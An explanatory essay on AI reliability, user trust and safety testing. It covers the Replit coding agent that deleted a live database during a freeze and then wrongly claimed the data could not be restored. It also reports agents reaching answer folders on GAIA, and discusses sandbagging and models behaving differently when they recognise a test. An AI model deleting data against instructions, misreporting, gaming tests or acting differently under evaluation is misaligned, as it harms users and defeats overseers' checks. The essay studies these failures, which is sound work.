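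People can generalise sensibly and still end up worse off with a better model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. Suppose a user gives the first model only arithmetic, but concludes that the second can do all three and gives it equal numbers of each kind of question. The first model will be right on every question it is given, and the second on only two thirds.

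The researchers tested whether this happens with real models by using BERT to simulate people's expectations and comparing these with the answers of eight models. If a simulated user has credence b that an answer will be right, the user scores b when it is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. The researchers then rescaled the average score to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α penalizes misplaced trust more heavily. Each α describes a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so the threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

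GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at the 50% threshold, 0.569, but the lowest at the 99% threshold, 0.379. The effect at high stakes is small, since the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392, and the result comes from simulated users and models that are now old. But Vafa and colleagues also found real examples. In one, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions the players in a soccer match had swapped, and the participants who saw this expected it to solve an almost identical problem, which it got wrong.

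### Judging a machine as if it were a person

People may make such mistakes because they judge an AI's abilities the way they judge a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and it did no better on problems that people found easy than on ones they found hard. But participants who had to predict its results expected it to do worse on the harder problems. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about three points, compared with about six and a half for a person's chances. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

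In a second experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would succeed 72% of the time if there were equal numbers of both, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI. But at the end, 34% of participants gave everything to the AI when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 15% did when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

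The same way of judging can also make people trust a good system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a usually accurate parenting-advice chatbot. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might make a mistake that a person could also make, such as explaining where to install the seat, or a stranger one, such as recommending a brand of baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more natural kind.

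Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found less sign of this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen mistakes on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen mistakes on complex ones bid 25 cents. The difference could easily be due to chance, although a survey found that mistakes on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI more. Seeing ten results and a summary of the error rate may have made the type of mistake less important to participants.

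More mistakes lowered the bids only slightly, from an average of 27 cents after one mistake to 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Caution, or doubt about their own ability to instruct the tool, could explain why people bid so little for a tool that succeeded nine times in ten, but it is harder to explain why they bid only six cents less for one that succeeded five times in ten.

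People also expect an AI to share their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked participants to make economic choices, including ones about risk and sharing money, and to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. On every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants' predictions also leaned towards their own choices, and the researchers found no evidence that experience with AI made predictions more accurate.

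Their model describes a person's prediction as

ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average person's choice) + r × (the AI's bias),

where the bias is the difference between the AI's choice and the average person's. An accurate prediction has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose Maria would put $20 of every $100 in a risky fund, the average person would put in $40, and the AI would put in $70. With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.3, she expects it to put in 8 + 24 + 9 = $41. She thinks she is accepting $21 more risk than she wants in return for saving time, but the true figure is $50. He and colleagues show that such mistakes can leave people worse off than if they had no AI to delegate to.

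### Warnings from the system itself

These mistakes would matter less if the system warned its users when it was likely to fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the language models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could solve. All of them stayed overconfident after repeated failures, although some, especially Claude models, became much less so.

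The Princeton group found that more recent models are better calibrated, meaning their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But users can't tell from calibration alone which answers to check. A model that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

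A good explanation isn't a reliable sign either. When a person correctly explains what a slant rhyme is (an imperfect rhyme, such as "home" and "none"), we expect them to recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models would recognise their own examples of such concepts. The incoherence scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the models contradicted themselves in 1% to 32% of cases.

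### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when a query returned no results. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself.

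Lemkin had assumed that the agent would obey the freeze. According to Tom's Hardware, he was still positive about the tool on the eighth day of his experiment and discovered the deletion on the ninth. Eight good days were weak evidence that such a failure was unlikely, because an agent with a 5% chance of failing this way each day would get through eight days without a failure about two thirds of the time.

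We can't tell whether inconsistency caused the deletion. The agent might have deleted the database every time it met that situation, or only once in a thousand times, and one incident can't show which. The agent said it panicked, but a language model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour that has little to do with the cause. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that tests with reworded instructions would have revealed whether the agent reliably obeyed a rule against deleting data. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test Replit's product.

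The deletion was possible only because the agent had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". Unlike an instruction in a conversation, removing the agent's access protects live data even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

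### A shop run by a language model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer trial, in which versions of the company's model Claude ran a small shop for its office staff. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked the model into selling things at a loss. In the second phase, the shop rarely had a losing week after Anthropic switched to newer models, required the model running the shop to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and let it see what each item had cost.

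Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, another copy of Claude, partly to stop it from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both gave up all the revenue from a sale. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. If the manager's goal was profit, this was inconsistent, because the refunds and credits gave away the money saved on discounts.

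Anthropic had assumed that the manager would catch the shopkeeper's mistakes, but the two used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of bad deals will both miss only 1% of them if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same deals, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing.

Some of the shop's failures had nothing to do with inconsistency. An employee proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. The manager agreed enthusiastically and suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, then cancelled the plan when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The model either didn't know the law or failed to apply it, and it might have made the same mistake on every attempt.

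In another case, staff were voting on a name for the manager. An employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. When someone then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", the shopkeeper announced that Mihir was now the real chief executive of the business. The shop worked well with customers who acted in good faith, but much less well with people looking for its weaknesses.

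### Agents that buy and bargain

Agents that trade will regularly deal with people who profit from their weaknesses. Some agents already trade with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a person let the Claude agent acting for them buy itself a present for less than $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

The earlier experiments on preferences show what the other side could exploit. Models that compared two texts, such as product descriptions, sometimes strongly favoured whichever came first. Suppose a purchasing agent compares two equally good suppliers and chooses the first on its list 70% of the time. Over 1,000 orders of $100 each, the first supplier will sell $70,000 worth of goods instead of $50,000, so it would gain by paying to be listed first. The buyer loses nothing while the offers are equally good, but the first supplier can raise its price a little and still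 win many of the orders.

Human buyers have biases too, but these differ from person to person. If thousands of companies use the same model, a supplier who finds a wording or a place in the list of offers that sways it can use that on all of them. In experiments, some models would pay more for a mug than they would sell it for, so a trader could use them as money pumps by repeatedly selling them a mug and buying it back for less. The experiments used hypothetical choices, so they don't show how much models making real purchases would lose. A company could protect itself by having the model compare offers in both orders, and by having an ordinary program enforce its price limits.

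### What the law expects

Inconsistency can be unfair even if it costs the organisation nothing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and refuses the same request in the other two. At that rate, two customers who make this request have a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% chance of getting different answers. The customer who is refused then has good reason to complain, even if the airline's total spending on refunds is what it planned.

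Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Here, "consistently" means maintaining a level of performance. A hiring system that judges 90% of applicants correctly every month has consistent accuracy, even if a trivial change to the layout of their CVs would make it reject some of them.

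The robustness requirement may cover that kind of failure, because under the article systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. But the article sets no numerical limit. Developers have to declare their system's accuracy and how they measured it, and technical standards are supposed to supply the details.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with the standards still unfinished, the European Commission proposed a delay. The new deadlines would be December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

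Organisations can also set their own limits, and the Princeton group recommends stricter ones for agents that act alone than for assistants whose work a person reviews. An agent that fails unpredictably in 10% of cases may be a useful assistant, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unsupervised. But the reviewer still has to notice the failures, and the experiments on trust suggest that people often misjudge where an AI will fail.

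### Passing a test

Arguments that a powerful AI system is safe often start from its behaviour in tests. A system that fails each independent test with probability q passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a failure rate of q or more with 95% confidence once this probability falls below 5%, which takes about 3/q passes in a row when q is small. A single pass rules out only failure rates above 95%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

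Even 300,000 passes are informative only if the tests resemble the situations where people will use the system. KataGo's many wins in self-play, for example, did not reveal its vulnerability to the ring attack. A test can also measure the wrong thing. The Princeton group audited its setup for GAIA and found that agents could open a folder containing the correct answers, and that in many cases they had gone straight to websites that published them. Some file names also revealed which benchmark the agents were taking. The group has fixed these problems, but the earlier scores partly reflected the agents' access to the answers.

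A system that recognises a test might behave differently during it. Its failures would then not be independent of the testing, so the calculation above would give no protection.

### Can an inconsistent system be dangerous?

A harmful plan with many steps requires reliable behaviour, so inconsistency might seem to make a system safer. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step, it will complete a 20-step plan only about 12% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* gives another example. Some researchers worry that a model might deliberately aim for a low score on a test to hide what it can do. To hit a particular score, the model has to know which questions it could answer, and overconfident models are bad at judging this.

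This protection is limited. Deleting a database may take only one step, and an agent that can try the 20-step plan 20 times, with nobody stopping it after a failure, has a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Inconsistent behaviour is also harder to catch in advance. A system that does something harmful once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a trial, but it will do harm about 100 times in a million runs.

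A consistent system isn't necessarily safe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that an agent could score well on every measure of reliability while pursuing goals that its users don't share. Someone who tested the agent thoroughly might predict its behaviour accurately and still find that behaviour unacceptable.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Other safety arguments infer a system's goal from what it has done and then predict what it will do next. The AI manager of Anthropic's shop wrote that it would allow no profit margin below 50%, and it cut discounts sharply. An observer might have concluded that it wanted profit and predicted that it would refuse to give refunds without good reason, but it gave them. If a system has no stable goal, such predictions will keep failing, and so will safety arguments that rely on them. This applies to reassuring predictions as much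 as to alarming ones. Even if an agent has protected its users' data a hundred times, we can't assume that it has a goal of protecting data and will therefore do so in an unfamiliar situation.

But the manager may have had a steady aim that the observer didn't recognise. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions the way a friend who wants to be nice would. The refunds, the onion contract and the announcement about Mihir all fit a system that tries to please whoever it is talking to. Such a system would do well with honest customers and badly with manipulative ones, as the shop did.

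Measuring how much a system's behaviour varies can't show which description is right. A poker player who bluffs at random does different things with the same cards, but has a single aim, which is to win money. That player's choices would vary a lot in a study of error-incoherence.

Finding an aim that fits everything a system has done is not enough, because almost any behaviour fits some aim. A better test is to find a situation in which the suggested aims lead to different actions, and to write down the predictions beforehand. For example, a customer could ask the model running the shop to talk them out of buying a tungsten cube. A model aiming for profit would still try to sell the cube, while one aiming to please would help the customer resist. If the model sometimes did one and sometimes the other, we couldn't safely use either aim to predict its more important decisions.
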